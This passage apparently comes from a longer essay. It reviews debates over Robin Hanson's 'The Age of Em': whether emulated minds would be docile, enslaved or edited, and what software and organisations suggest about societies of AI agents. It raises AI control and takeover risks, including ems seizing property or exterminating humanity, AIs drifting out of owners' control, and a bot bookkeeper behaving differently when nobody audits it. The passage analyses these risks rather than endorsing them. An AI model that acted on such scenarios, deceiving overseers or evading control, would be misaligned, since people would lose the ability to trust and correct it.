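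Psychologists usually find a correlation of about 0.2 between conscientiousness and job performance. If docility had the same correlation, the average member of the thousand would be more docile than about 86 per cent of humanity, but roughly one in seven would still be less docile than the average person. With a correlation of 0.5, only about one in a thousand would be less docile than the average person. Caplan's forecast therefore holds only if docility is closely tied to productivity or employers select for it separately. The calculation is rough, because a correlation measured among ordinary workers may not hold for such extreme ones.

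Docility probably falls well short of 0.5 among free workers. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reports that psychologists group docility with passivity, which is most strongly associated with neuroticism, and also with agreeableness and low openness. Neurotic people are less productive, agreeable people are more productive in most jobs, and the effect of openness depends on the job.

But employers might select for docility anyway. Caplan (2016) argued that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them, which is why slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers". Hanson, in *My Caplan Turing Test*, answered that docility would be such a high priority only if rebellions were frequent and costly, and that slavery would then be at a disadvantage to free labour. But an employer who screens one em before making a million copies pays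 for the screening once, so it could be worth doing even if rebellions were rare. Hanson argues more convincingly that docility doesn't suit jobs in which workers must take the initiative or persuade others. An employer who selected for it there would be giving up output for safety.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson also points out that workers have already varied widely. He says men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Workers in rich countries now accept far more open ranking than most foragers or farmers would have, yet historians still use what they know about living people to understand people of the past. If ems worked twelve hours a day, seven days a week, their 84-hour week would be longer than those of 1850, but not so much longer that the comparison becomes useless.

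Hanson thinks the best evidence about ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and he knows none who are robot-like. They are better evidence than the average human, but many of them run things, and an economy of trillions of ems would also have many subordinate jobs. A brilliant chief executive might make a poor assistant to her own copy. Hanson himself expects ems to flatter their bosses more than people do now and criticise them less. One way to settle the matter would be to study how compliant the best nurses, clerks and junior programmers are.

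### An audit of five pages

Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of his book, because he thought that most of it didn't depend on how docile ems are. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan drew the pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and commented on one claim after another. He then lowered his estimate of the share that was wrong from 90 to 80 per cent.

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson scored the same comments differently. He set aside four of the 23 passages Caplan quoted, including two that he thought Caplan had misread and one that Caplan said he couldn't judge. Caplan disagreed with 12 of the other 19, or 63 per cent. Half of those disagreements came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like, and without them the disagreement rate was 31 per cent.

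Neither Hanson's nor Caplan's figure is precise. Even if the 19 passages were independent, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. Hanson also counted seven passages as agreed, though Caplan's only comment on three of them was that they were very vague but OK.

Caplan's individual judgements are more useful than the totals. He agreed that firms could copy their most productive teams whole and quickly displace rivals, and that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems. He saw no reason for robot-like ems to form clans, since they would belong to their owners' teams. He also rejected Hanson's forecasts about em identity. In response to the suggestion that ems, who never fall physically ill, would plead temporary mental illness to get out of things, he wrote that a robot-like em wouldn't make excuses.

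### Caplan's case for slavery

Caplan expects a large majority of ems to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". Caplan (2016) argues that most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't either. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and the conditions in which the copies wake up. Without moral or legal barriers, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers would be ignorance of how much they could do. An owner could find this out for ems by running a few dozen copies under threat of death, and could then punish any later copy that achieved less than they did. Docile ems wouldn't rebel, so human control would last. Caplan isn't troubled by this because he doesn't think ems would be conscious.

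Caplan uses the same point about information to explain why slave owners often offered rewards as well as punishments. An owner who threatened to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill nine out of ten. Copies of one em all have the same ability, so an owner could set a demanding but achievable quota.

This works best for short tasks that many copies repeat. Hanson expects temporary copies to do most em work, often in tasks of about an hour, so there would be plenty of suitable tasks. It works much less well for a lawyer three weeks into a negotiation that no other copy has conducted. Copies who knew the purpose of the test might also hold back, and since they think alike, many might do so.

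Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that if a human owner checked once a day on ems running at a thousand times human speed, nearly three years would pass for the ems between checks. He compared this to the longest sea voyages of past centuries, which were not a typical setting for successful slavery. The owner could employ em overseers, but McCluskey expected them to feel the same sympathy for em workers that human managers feel for human ones. Caplan, however, thinks field slaves' overseers got the job partly for their lack of sympathy. An owner who found one callous em could copy it as often as necessary.

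### What the history of slavery shows

Hanson replied that most people in history weren't slaves, even where competition was strong. He put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrected the American figure, writing that slaves were at least 25 per cent of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina. The answer in the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, was that 10 per cent was the figure for the whole United States.

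Even the right percentages would be weak evidence about ems, because they partly reflect how hard slaves were to obtain. Hanson says that most slaves were war captives, and that their numbers usually fell between wars because interest rates were too high for owners to profit from raising slave children. Copying removes this limit, and Hanson accepts that if slavery were legal, copies of one enslaved em could fill a whole sector. He therefore thinks the important question is which arrangement gets the most out of workers.

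Hanson distinguishes four arrangements. Under full control, an owner directs the slave's actions and enforces orders with pain, as in mines, galleys and cotton fields. Under mixed control, which was more common for domestic slaves and in complex jobs, slaves decide many details themselves, rarely suffer pain and may keep some of what they earn. Under debt, workers owe payments but mostly choose their own jobs and homes. Under ransom, slaves or their associates buy back the rights, often with borrowed money. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, which would make full control inefficient, and concludes that "debt should be good enough".

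The American South fits that conclusion poorly, because slave owners there did not turn their slaves into debtors. Hanson suggested that credit markets had failed or, more plausibly, that full control was especially productive on plantations. Bradley Hansen objected that well-developed credit markets had financed the purchase of slaves, which makes the plantation explanation more likely. Full control may therefore be profitable wherever an overseer can easily measure the work, and an hour-long task done by a thousand identical copies is easier to measure than a day of picking cotton.

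Caplan's main example of skilled work under threat is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and quickly built a bomb. He adds that other Soviet and Nazi forced labour was unproductive because the camps existed mainly to crush enemies. But the bomb project doesn't isolate the effect of fear, because the scientists also had privileges, patriotic motives and stolen American designs. Even so, they took about four years from the start of the crash programme in 1945, while the Americans, whose scientists could resign, took about three. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa left the Soviet project after quarrelling with its head, and lost his posts but was not killed. Hanson would call the Soviet arrangement mixed control. The project shows that skilled people can produce excellent work under coercion, but not that they produce more than free people do.

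Hanson and Caplan also disagree about the first ems. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson argues that early scans would destroy the brain, so people would volunteer only if they regarded ems as human and expected decent treatment. Without volunteers, someone would have to kill people against their will to scan them. The first ems would therefore probably have some legal protection, but it might not last for their later copies, and it wouldn't help an em whose file somebody steals.

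Caplan thinks sympathy is the main thing that prevents slavery today, and he expects people to treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like videogame characters. His evidence includes episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's attitudes change as soon as they discover that someone is a machine. Hanson preferred a 2007 study by Heather Gray and colleagues, who asked people to compare the minds of 13 characters. Two factors, the capacity to feel and the capacity to plan and act, explained most of the answers, and people tended to like characters that scored high on either factor and to want them to be happy. If that is right, people should sympathize with an em that plainly felt and planned, whatever it was made of. But the study's one robot scored very low on the capacity to feel, which is closer to Caplan's view. That robot was a simple machine with a movable face,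 and an em would behave much more like a person, so the result doesn't settle how people would treat ems.

### Domar's hypothesis

Russian peasants were free in 1550 but serfs a hundred years later. The economist Evsey Domar explained this change in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). Russia had conquered large areas of good soil along the Volga, and peasants were leaving the central estates to farm there. As long as they could move, landowners had to compete for them, and wages absorbed most of what the land produced. The government needed landowners who could afford to fight its wars, so it gradually took away the peasants' right to leave. Domar generalised from this case that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, though any two can.

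He also gave a condition for when slavery ends. An owner who cares only about profit will free his slaves if

P_f − P_s > W_f − W_s

Here P_f and P_s are what a free worker and a slave produce, W_f is the free worker's wage, and W_s is the cost of keeping a slave. In the em lawyer example, a thousand lawyers each earned $10 an hour and cost $1 an hour to run. Suppose slaves produce a fifth less than free workers. Freeing one would add $2 an hour to output but cost the owner $9 an hour more in pay, so the owner keeps the slave. Once there are a million lawyers, a free one produces and earns $1 an hour, while a slave produces 80 cents and still costs $1, so the owner loses money by keeping slaves.

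Domar thought that when a farming population grows until wages reach subsistence, owning people "becomes pointless" and landowners live on rent instead. Hanson makes the same argument about ems in his book's summary, where he says that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. A reader at Overcoming Bias calculated that if ems earn 0.1 per cent more than subsistence, an owner who spends 0.1 per cent of an em's running cost on monitoring has already used up the gain.

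The result depends on wages falling very close to the cost of hardware, and Hanson forecasts only that they will fall to within about a factor of four. If an em costs $1 an hour to run and a free one earns $4, a slave who produces a fifth less still brings in $3.20, which leaves the owner $2.20 an hour. Slavery is also most profitable at the start, when ems are scarce and wages are high, and lawmakers would probably have to decide the status of ems during that period. If they allowed slavery, Domar's reasoning suggests that owners would later lose interest in it, but an enslaved em might live through centuries of subjective time before then.

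Owning the right to copy a mind can also be profitable even when owning its labour isn't. In the licensing example, the owner of the only suitable mind collected $148,000 an hour, although each copy earned only enough to cover its hardware. An em with a rare talent might therefore be free to choose its employer but have no control over who copies it.

The historical evidence for Domar's hypothesis is mixed. Labour in England became much scarcer after the Black Death, but serfdom didn't return, and Domar had to turn to politics to explain why. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) reports that comparisons between countries show no clear link between plentiful land and serfdom. It therefore compares villages within Bohemia in 1757, where the same laws applied to everyone. Landlords extracted more forced labour in villages with more land per worker, though the effect was moderate.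 This supports the hypothesis where political institutions stay the same, but the arrival of ems would probably change them.

The Bohemian records also support Hanson's claim about complex work. Landlords used forced labour for unskilled tasks that were easy to supervise, but they paid wages, often to their own serfs, for tasks that needed care.

Klein and colleagues also describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky in which scarce labour raises the price of what landlords sell, so they want more forced labour, but also gives workers better alternatives, which makes them harder to hold. Abundant em labour would reverse both effects. An owner would gain little from coercion but would also need little of it, because an em that left might not earn enough to pay for hardware elsewhere.

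Freedom might then be worth less than it sounds. Conning's formal version of Domar's hypothesis, in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, makes the outcome depend partly on who owns the land. For ems, hardware would take the place of land. Another reader at Overcoming Bias expected hardware owners to prefer a free and driven em to a slave, because they could take nearly all her earnings as rent. She could own property and refuse orders, but she would cease to exist as soon as a copy of some other em outbid her for the computer.

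### What Hanson leaves open

Farrell complained in Washington Monthly that he couldn't tell whether Hanson's ems were free agents or slaves. To Farrell, Hanson sometimes seemed to argue that ems could find out if somebody had enslaved them and refuse to cooperate, which would push society towards fairly free markets. At other times Hanson seemed to him to think that the broad forecasts would hold either way. Hanson told Caplan that he had been careful not to claim that ems wouldn't be slaves, and had said only that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be.

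Whether ems are slaves or free makes little difference to some forecasts. If copying is cheap, the work of either costs roughly the price of hardware. But slaves can't borrow, own shares, sue or save for retirement, so the forecasts about clans as financial and legal units hold only if ems are free.

Farrell mentioned a model by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that shows why an argument from efficiency can't settle the matter. In their "jungle", there are no property rights and the strong take what they want from the weak. The jungle still reaches a stable outcome that is efficient in the economist's sense that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. So even if competition pushes em society towards efficiency, as Hanson expects, the result could be either a market or a jungle.

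Hannu Rajaniemi's novels, which Farrell offered as a counter-example, are closer to the jungle, since their rulers reshape and break emulated minds. Novels can't show that this is likely, but these describe a power that slave owners lacked, which is why slave owners had to use threats or rewards. An owner who could edit a worker's motives would need threats and rewards much less, and Hanson's argument that slavery harms motivation would lose most of its force.

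### How much editing it would take

In his review at Slate Star Codex, Alexander argued that even the limited tweaks Hanson allows could remove most human behaviour. Hanson thinks ems might suppress their sexual desires, perhaps with a switch. Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied that he could already do this with a high dose of the antidepressant Paxil. A tweak could imitate the drug's effect in one small region of the brain without affecting the rest of the brain or the body.

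Stimulants such as Adderall help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and harm to health. An employer who could reload a worker from a backup would have little reason to worry about either. In Alexander's example, an em who drafts contracts starts to wonder about philosophy, and his employer raises his simulated dose instead of dismissing him. Alexander also expects direct control over the brain's reward centres. Ems who controlled their own could feel content whatever they were doing, so leisure would hardly matter. If their bosses had control, he thinks the ems would be worse off than slaves, because they might never want to think about anything except their task.

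Alexander sees such ems as a step towards an economy that serves no one, an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, and its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Banks run by other algorithms replace its shareholders, and trucks that carry raw materials between factories replace its customers. Each change raises efficiency, and the economy keeps growing even when nobody is left to enjoy what it produces.

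Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, answered that Alexander underrates how useful human habits are. Breaks raise output even in well-motivated workers, and a wandering mind helps people notice hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and take part in office politics, and love and sex can help to form and maintain those relationships. Hanson's example was Alexander himself, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job. Hanson doubted that drugs to stop Alexander's mind wandering would make him more productive overall. He thinks employers would do better to repair and repurpose existing parts of the mind than to discard them, though he offers no assurance about the long term.

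Parts of this reply are weaker for ems than for people. Employers can replace a tired em with a rested copy instead of giving it a break, at least when the new copy needs little briefing. A wandering mind is useful to someone with months to follow up an idea, but much less useful to a copy that will end within the hour. Office politics may win one worker a promotion at a colleague's expense without raising the firm's output, and the employer would then want to edit it out. Employers have more reason to keep friendship and trust within a team, because these may help the whole team work better.

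Employers also need only one successful edit. A reader of Hanson's reply pointed out that if researchers could run an em on 10 per cent less computing power, its copies could take over an industry. The researchers could collect a share of the wages until somebody produced a better version, so many people would look for such edits. Hanson's case therefore holds only if nearly every attempt to strip out human behaviour loses more than it gains, in nearly every kind of job.

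A drug trial gives Hanson some support. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy adults a placebo or one of three stimulants and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. On stimulants, people spent longer and tried more combinations, but their solutions were worse. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs. Employers would start with exceptionally good workers, so simulating the effects of stimulants might make those workers perform worse. But the trial tested single doses of drugs that affect the whole brain, and engineers with thousands of copies to experiment on might find changes that work better.

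If ems existed, researchers could settle much of the dispute by experiment. They could give edited and unedited copies of the same em the same jobs and compare the results after an hour, a month and ten years. At a thousand times human speed, the ten-year trial would take less than four days. As jobs become longer, less predictable and more dependent on other people, the edited copies should fall behind if Hanson is right and stay ahead if Alexander is. The researchers would have to measure the output of whole teams, since a worker who is good at office politics may look more productive than she is.

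Until then, the evidence has to come from people. Longer trials of stimulants in skilled jobs would help. Historians could also compare Soviet engineers who designed aircraft as prisoners with those in ordinary design bureaus, if they could match the two groups by ability and resources.

### The forecasts that survive

If employers copy unusually docile people, if owners enslave ems or if engineers edit them heavily, different parts of *The Age of Em* fail.

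| Forecast | Very docile originals | Enslaved ems | Heavily edited ems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em work costs about as much as its hardware | Holds | Holds, plus the cost of control | Holds |
| Signal delays keep fast ems close together | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Firms train a few ems and copy them | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Firms copy whole teams | Holds | Holds | Holds if teamwork survives |
| Clans borrow and are legally liable | Doubtful | Fails | Doubtful |
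| Ems retire on their savings | Holds if they want to | Fails | Doubtful |
| Ems marry and are religious | Doubtful | Depends on the owner | Probably fails |

The forecasts in the first three rows depend on the cost of copying and the speed of light, so they would hold even if ems had almost no human traits left. Forecasts that assume ems want or own something are much less reliable.

The forecast that biological humans will retire in comfort is unusual because it becomes safer if ems are less human. Caplan argued that if each generation of human-like ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of a seizure within one human year. That figure implies roughly a hundred em generations in the year, each with the same independent risk. Hanson doesn't dismiss the danger. When Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson had put the chance of ems exterminating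 mankind within a year at 30 per cent, Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 per cent. Docile ems would be less likely to seize property or exterminate mankind, though humans might then have to fear whoever gave the ems their orders.

A heavily edited em would no longer behave like the original person, so it would not be an em in the strict sense. Human behavior would be poor evidence about it, and a forecaster would learn more from studying bots.

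## Predicting a society of bots from software and organisations

Bots have no human originals, so forecasters can't predict their behaviour by asking what those people would have done. Hanson instead drew on the history of software and organisations, which people already build and try to control. In *An Outside View of AI Control*, a 2017 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he imagined a world in which software does nearly every job and ems never become feasible. He assumed that innovation would stay about as scattered as it is now, so that no single AI suddenly overtakes the rest, and that producing things would matter much more than war or theft. He then took the outside view, expecting each problem in that world to resemble past problems of the same kind.

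### Conway's law and the survival of firms

Hanson's forecast begins with Conway's law, which holds that the structure of software tends to copy the structure of the organisation that makes it. The computer scientist Melvin Conway published the idea in 1968. In one of his examples, a research company assigned five people to write one compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run, and three people to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

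Hanson inferred that organisations usually need to keep their familiar lines of communication and authority more than their software needs any particular structure. If so, bots could take over most of the work without greatly changing how it is divided. Tasks would still fall into recognisable jobs, firms, professions, industries, cities and nations, because people would have written the software to fit those divisions.

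The evidence for the law itself is fairly good. In 2016 Lyra Colfer and Carliss Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of whether the ties between people match the technical links in what they make. Studies of firms and industries generally supported the idea, but studies of open collaborative projects, such as software written by scattered volunteers, generally didn't. Colfer and Baldwin explained the match as a way to save scarce mental effort. People who work on closely linked parts have to talk a lot, which is easiest if they're on the same team.

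That explanation weakens Hanson's use of the law. Bots that can exchange messages easily and read a whole program at once have less need to save effort in this way. Conway's law therefore supports forecasting that bot society will start with people's firms and jobs, but how long it keeps them depends on what else sustains them. Hanson mentions economies of scale and network effects, which don't depend on human minds. For example, a delivery firm with twice as many parcels can plan shorter routes per parcel whether people or bots drive the vans.

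He also expected bots to be trained much as people are now. Firms teach job-specific skills and leave general education to others. Organisations would likewise write specialised software close to where they use it and get their general tools from further away. This prediction has held up well, since a few developers now train general models and many other firms adapt them to particular jobs.

### Narrow tasks, broad tasks and control

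Human brains are all about the same size, and each can both do a task and think about how to do it better, when to do it and who else might do it. Hanson called this kind of thinking "meta-tasks". For example, a warehouse packer who keeps reaching across the bench for tape will eventually move the tape. Among bots, Hanson expected one program to do the packing and a very different one to rearrange the bench, so most programs would have a narrow job.

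Hanson thought that software doing a narrow job, except in weapons, carries only the familiar risks that it will do the job badly or that an enemy will take control of it. A program that packs boxes extremely well endangers nobody, even if nobody understands how it works. Software that pursues the wrong goal very effectively is mainly dangerous in jobs with a wide scope, such as investment, management, law and government. Hanson expected people to know this and to put most of their effort to control software into those jobs.

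For these broad tasks, he compared bots to organisations. Over thousands of years, people learned to live with rulers, markets, clans, guilds and government agencies, all of which can drift out of control. An agency may keep looking useful while working mainly to preserve itself. The people hurt most are usually those who set up or take part in the organisation. Likewise, investors who let an AI run their firm may lose their money, and citizens who let one decide whom to jail may be jailed themselves. But the damage would mostly stay local.

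Hanson expected such drift to do some harm but not to be fatal. Suppose waste and parasites take 20 per cent of an output of 100, leaving the owners 80. If output grows to 1,000 and waste and parasites then take 40 per cent, the owners still get 600.

He thought bots would almost surely use some version of law, property rights, constitutions and command hierarchies to control one another, because these methods are effective and well established. People could get some protection by sharing these institutions with bots, since a law that stops bots from stealing from each other may also stop them from stealing from people.

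Even in this mostly peaceful world, he saw a serious danger in speed. He estimated that an AI economy might double every month, 180 times as fast as one that doubles every 15 years. If wars and revolutions sped up by the same factor, an upheaval that now happens once a century would happen about every seven months, or about 90 times in fifty years. People who stayed slow would need fast allies, either ems or friendly software.

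### The grant and the planned book

Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* describes a grant for Hanson to study this kind of world. The funder gave his university $277,435 for three years of work from June 2016. That total includes $12,910 added in 2017 to cover the rising cost of releasing him from teaching.

Hanson proposed to assume that human-level AI would come mainly from the steady accumulation of separate software tools and packages. He would also assume that their costs and values follow patterns familiar in software, and that nobody dominates their development. From these assumptions, he would work out the social consequences during and after the change.

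Open Philanthropy didn't consider this the most likely path for AI, but it wanted more scenarios analysed. It thought highly of *The Age of Em*, though it didn't agree with all of it. Its main worry was that the scenario might turn out to be very unlikely for reasons that could have been foreseen, such as advanced AI being very different from other kinds of software.

The funder hoped the work would lead to a book, but none seems to have appeared. Hanson's next book, *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), written with Kevin Simler, is about hidden human motives. Probably the closest published result is a 2020 paper by Keller Scholl and Hanson, which examined expert ratings of how automated 832 kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019. Twenty-five features of a job predicted these ratings fairly well, and the best predictors stayed the same over the twenty years. Scholl and Hanson saw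 no sign yet of a revolution in automation. Their data fit a slow accumulation of tools, but the data end just before general AI models came into wide use.

### What general models changed

The funder's worry has largely come true. Developers now train one large model on a vast body of human text, and the same model can draft a contract, write a program and answer a customer's complaint. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson held that intelligence comes from having many tools, none of them fully general. He might still be right about what goes on inside a model, whose range could come from many small skills, but he was wrong to assume that those skills would arrive as separate products.

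His forecasts of timing have failed too. In 2017 he thought AI able to do nearly all jobs was several centuries away unless ems came first, and in 2019 he still thought it was at least a century away. Software doesn't yet do nearly all jobs, but within ten years of the 2017 estimate general models were doing skilled work in many fields, and nobody could now defend the pace of progress that estimate was based on.

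Hanson had also argued that if AI advances in many small steps, it should arrive within perhaps 10 per cent of the expected time. The progress of the past decade is too fast to fit that margin on a forecast of two centuries, so either some steps were large or there were far more each year than he thought. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began in 2017 as an improvement in machine translation and looks like a large step. Even so, the advance did not stay with one company. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports that the accuracy of agents built on models from three leading companies rose dramatically over about two years. Hanson's assumption that no single AI would leave the rest behind has therefore been much more accurate than his dates.

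Hanson's advice to put off work on controlling AI depended more directly on the dates than his other advice did. He compared such work to founding a field for the study of nuclear war in the year 1000. He thought people usually learn to control things by watching real examples, and that it is better to save resources until those exist. Bots are now at work, so his own rule supports studying how to control them.

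The forecast that danger would be confined to a few broad systems assumed separate tools for separate tasks. A general model that fills in invoices can also draft the company's strategy, so the risk depends more on what users let it do than on which program they bought. Users of the same model also share its faults, so Hanson's argument that losses stay local works only if firms use separate software. If a thousand firms each had their own software with a 1 per cent chance of serious failure in a year, about ten would fail in a typical year. If they all relied on one model with a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that affects every user, none would fail in most years, but about once a century all thousand would fail together.

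General models also undermine his forecast that separate software would handle meta-tasks. An agent that plans a job, does it and revises the plan combines tasks and meta-tasks, as a human worker does. This is a new reason to expect familiar jobs to last, and it doesn't rely on Conway's law, which now applies mainly to the ordinary software around a model. Nobody divided the model's knowledge of medicine and law between two teams, so if the two professions stay separate, it will probably be because of licences and liability.

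Companies may still have to give bots narrow jobs to make them reliable. Narayanan's team found that reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points while accuracy rose sharply. Narayanan thinks that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, work without supervision, and handle tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. A firm that wants unsupervised work on such tasks therefore needs something closer to purpose-built software, the kind Hanson expected to see everywhere.

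The pattern of mistakes also affects how firms divide the work. If an agent with a 70 per cent success rate always succeeds at the same tasks, a manager can give it those and leave the rest to people. If it can fail unpredictably at any task, someone has to check everything it does, and the amount of checking grows with the number of bots.

Hanson's forecast that law, property and hierarchy will persist depends on no bot or alliance of bots becoming strong enough to ignore everyone else. It does not depend on separate tools or on his dates. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critique from 2023, grants that large organisations are in a sense superintelligent and that people mostly keep them under control. But it predicts that AI will become far more intelligent than any organisation, so our success in controlling organisations would be very weak evidence that we could control AI. Hanson replied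 in the comments that critics can't use an AI's later superintelligence to explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth. Others answered that developers lack good measures of which abilities are dangerous, and that ordinary companies release software full of bugs. The comparison with organisations is useful while many systems of similar ability can check one another, but it gives no reason to think that this balance will last.

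### Human writing and human roles

Hanson has also argued that bots may come to act like people, even though they are not copies of any particular person, because developers train them on human writing and sell them to do human jobs. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and some people now argue that a model trained on human thought is closer to an upload than to an alien.

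On 25 September 2026 Hanson published a post, "Don't Other AIs", which opens by asking the chatbot Grok 4.6 to summarise how people usually "other" outsiders. To other someone is to treat them as alien and threatening because they are different. Hanson had been accusing people who worry about AI of this for several years. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructed and answered Hanson's argument in January 2024, in one of a series of essays on otherness and control.

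In Carlsmith's account, Hanson argues that designers and competition will make AIs think and act roughly like people, because AIs have to fit into "roughly-human-shaped social roles", and that legal and social incentives will restrain them as they restrain us. He also argues that future humans will differ from us more than we like to think, since human values have changed enormously, mostly through competition and economic change rather than careful reflection, and would go on changing even without AI. Hanson concludes that people who fear future AIs much more than future humans are simply favouring their own group.

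Carlsmith replied that fear of what is different can be reasonable. If Bob likes to murder and you don't, it makes sense to worry about Bob gaining power. People also usually justify tolerance by pointing to something shared, such as being a person or being able to suffer, which is why it's acceptable to own a laptop but not a slave. He added that even the writers most worried about AI generally care about the welfare of AIs and don't mind what material a mind is made of.

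On the main point, he thought Hanson moved too quickly from the claim that developers will train AIs to fit the human economy to the claim that AIs will have values like ours. He also thought Hanson too readily assumed that the law would still protect people if AIs held most of the physical power. He was more sympathetic to the argument about human values, and admitted some discomfort with controlling the values of future people or AIs. But if their values would horrify us even after we had thought them through, he saw that as a reason for more control.

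For forecasting, Carlsmith's objection to the argument from roles is the stronger one. A bot that works as a bookkeeper has to answer messages politely, pay bills on time and follow the accounting rules, or its employer will replace it. This makes it likely that bots in that job will behave much like good human bookkeepers on an ordinary day, but it is weak evidence about what they would do if nobody audited the accounts. A human bookkeeper might stay honest out of conscience or fear of prison, and a forecaster would need to know what, if anything, would keep a bot honest.

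Training on human writing has a similar limit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which Farrell wrote with the statistician Cosma Shalizi, describes language models as compressed summaries of the text they learn from. Training a statistical model to do well on average makes it more accurate in common situations and less accurate in rare ones, and its output may not show when a situation is new. Bots should therefore resemble people most in situations that people have often written about. People have rarely written about teams of a thousand copies that share one employer and have no families, so the resemblance is likely to be weakest where bot society differs most from ours.

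Farrell and Shalizi also conclude that it is a mistake to see these models as agents in the making with motives of their own. They compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce a complicated world to something people can act on. A baker can learn from a price that wheat is scarce without learning why, and a census summarises millions of lives in a table. On this view, bots are a new way of organising people, and the history of bureaucracy is better evidence about them than the history of workers. This seems right for a model that an official uses to summarise files. It fits less well when a company sets bots to bargain with other bots, because the result depends on how the bots act, whether or not they have motives.

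Another part of Hanson's case, which a commenter thought Carlsmith had missed, is that AIs may not all join forces against people, though stories about AI often assume they will. The commenter pointed out that clever people could in principle band together against everyone else but never do, because they don't see themselves as a group and have little to gain from it. Future conflicts might likewise set some people and their bots against others. A second commenter thought people could fare much the same as if the AIs had united, unless many of the AIs were reliably on their side. Clever people are also a much looser group than copies of one model, which share their training and may respond to the same events in the same way.

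### The comparison with earlier technologies

If human roles make bots behave like people, it matters how long those roles last. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", expect work to change very slowly but eventually look radically different. They consider AI a powerful technology, comparing it to electricity and the industrial revolution, and call it "normal" because they think it spreads for the same reasons as earlier technologies.

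Their framework has four stages. Researchers improve a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn to work with them, and finally organisations and laws change to suit. Narayanan's main example of the last stage is the electrification of factories. Early factories had one large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners at first just replaced the engine with an electric one, and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, when owners realised they could deliver power wherever they wanted it and rearranged the whole factory around the flow of work. Narayanan expects similarly small gains at first from bots that simply take a human worker's place.

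This weakens Hanson's argument from roles in the long run. If bots are most useful after firms reorganise, then the jobs designed for humans, which train bots to act like people, are temporary. For instance, Narayanan speculates that cheap and reliable programming could lead each team to make its own software, and that there might then be little need for software companies. By Conway's law, that software would mirror the organisations that use it.

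In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology's social effects are much harder to predict than its abilities. They cite Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years up to 2026. Its technical forecasts were remarkably accurate, but its forecasts of social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. This is only one case, but it suggests that knowing what bots can do will not be enough to predict how they or their users will organise.

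Narayanan and Kapoor also limit how far ahead they forecast. They write that at the start of the industrial revolution, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They therefore forecast the transition and say little about a society in which most workers are already software.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens argues that AI may be very different from these earlier technologies, and suspects that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. A slow start is consistent with both views, because a technology that will eventually replace nearly all workers could also begin gradually, as it does in Hanson's growth model from the 1990s. Narayanan cites growing employment among radiologists and programmers in favour of his framework, but either view would predict this for the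 early years.

*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one way the comparison may fail. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work. If machines take over mental work too, it isn't clear what people would turn to next.

One problem is that a single comparison can imply several claims. As *AI is (not) the new* (2026) points out, someone who likens AI to the printing press might mean the scale on which it spreads information, its challenge to established authorities or the speed of cultural change, and each would suggest a different policy. The comparison with electricity mainly concerns delay. It provides no evidence about whether bots will form groups, own property or obey the law, because electric motors did none of these things.

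Even the claim about delay depends on what caused the delay. Factory owners had to replace buildings and machinery, and managers and workers had to learn new methods. Some of today's delays would remain however clever the bots were. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years and need thousands of patients. But the time people need to learn new methods matters less as bots take over management too.

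New firms could show which kind of delay matters more. A company that starts with bots in most of its jobs has no old layout to replace and few managers to retrain. If such companies still need decades to displace older rivals, then law, customers and the physical world are probably slowing them, and the comparison with electricity will have worked for bots too. If they need only a few years, the delay in the electric factories probably came mostly from the people and buildings already there.

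## What populations of AI agents do today

Companies and hobbyists now run AI agents in groups of a few dozen to many thousands, so researchers can compare forecasts about bots with what bots do. These groups often behave in ways that look human. The agents settle on conventions, write about founding religions, haggle over prices and copy each other's bad habits.

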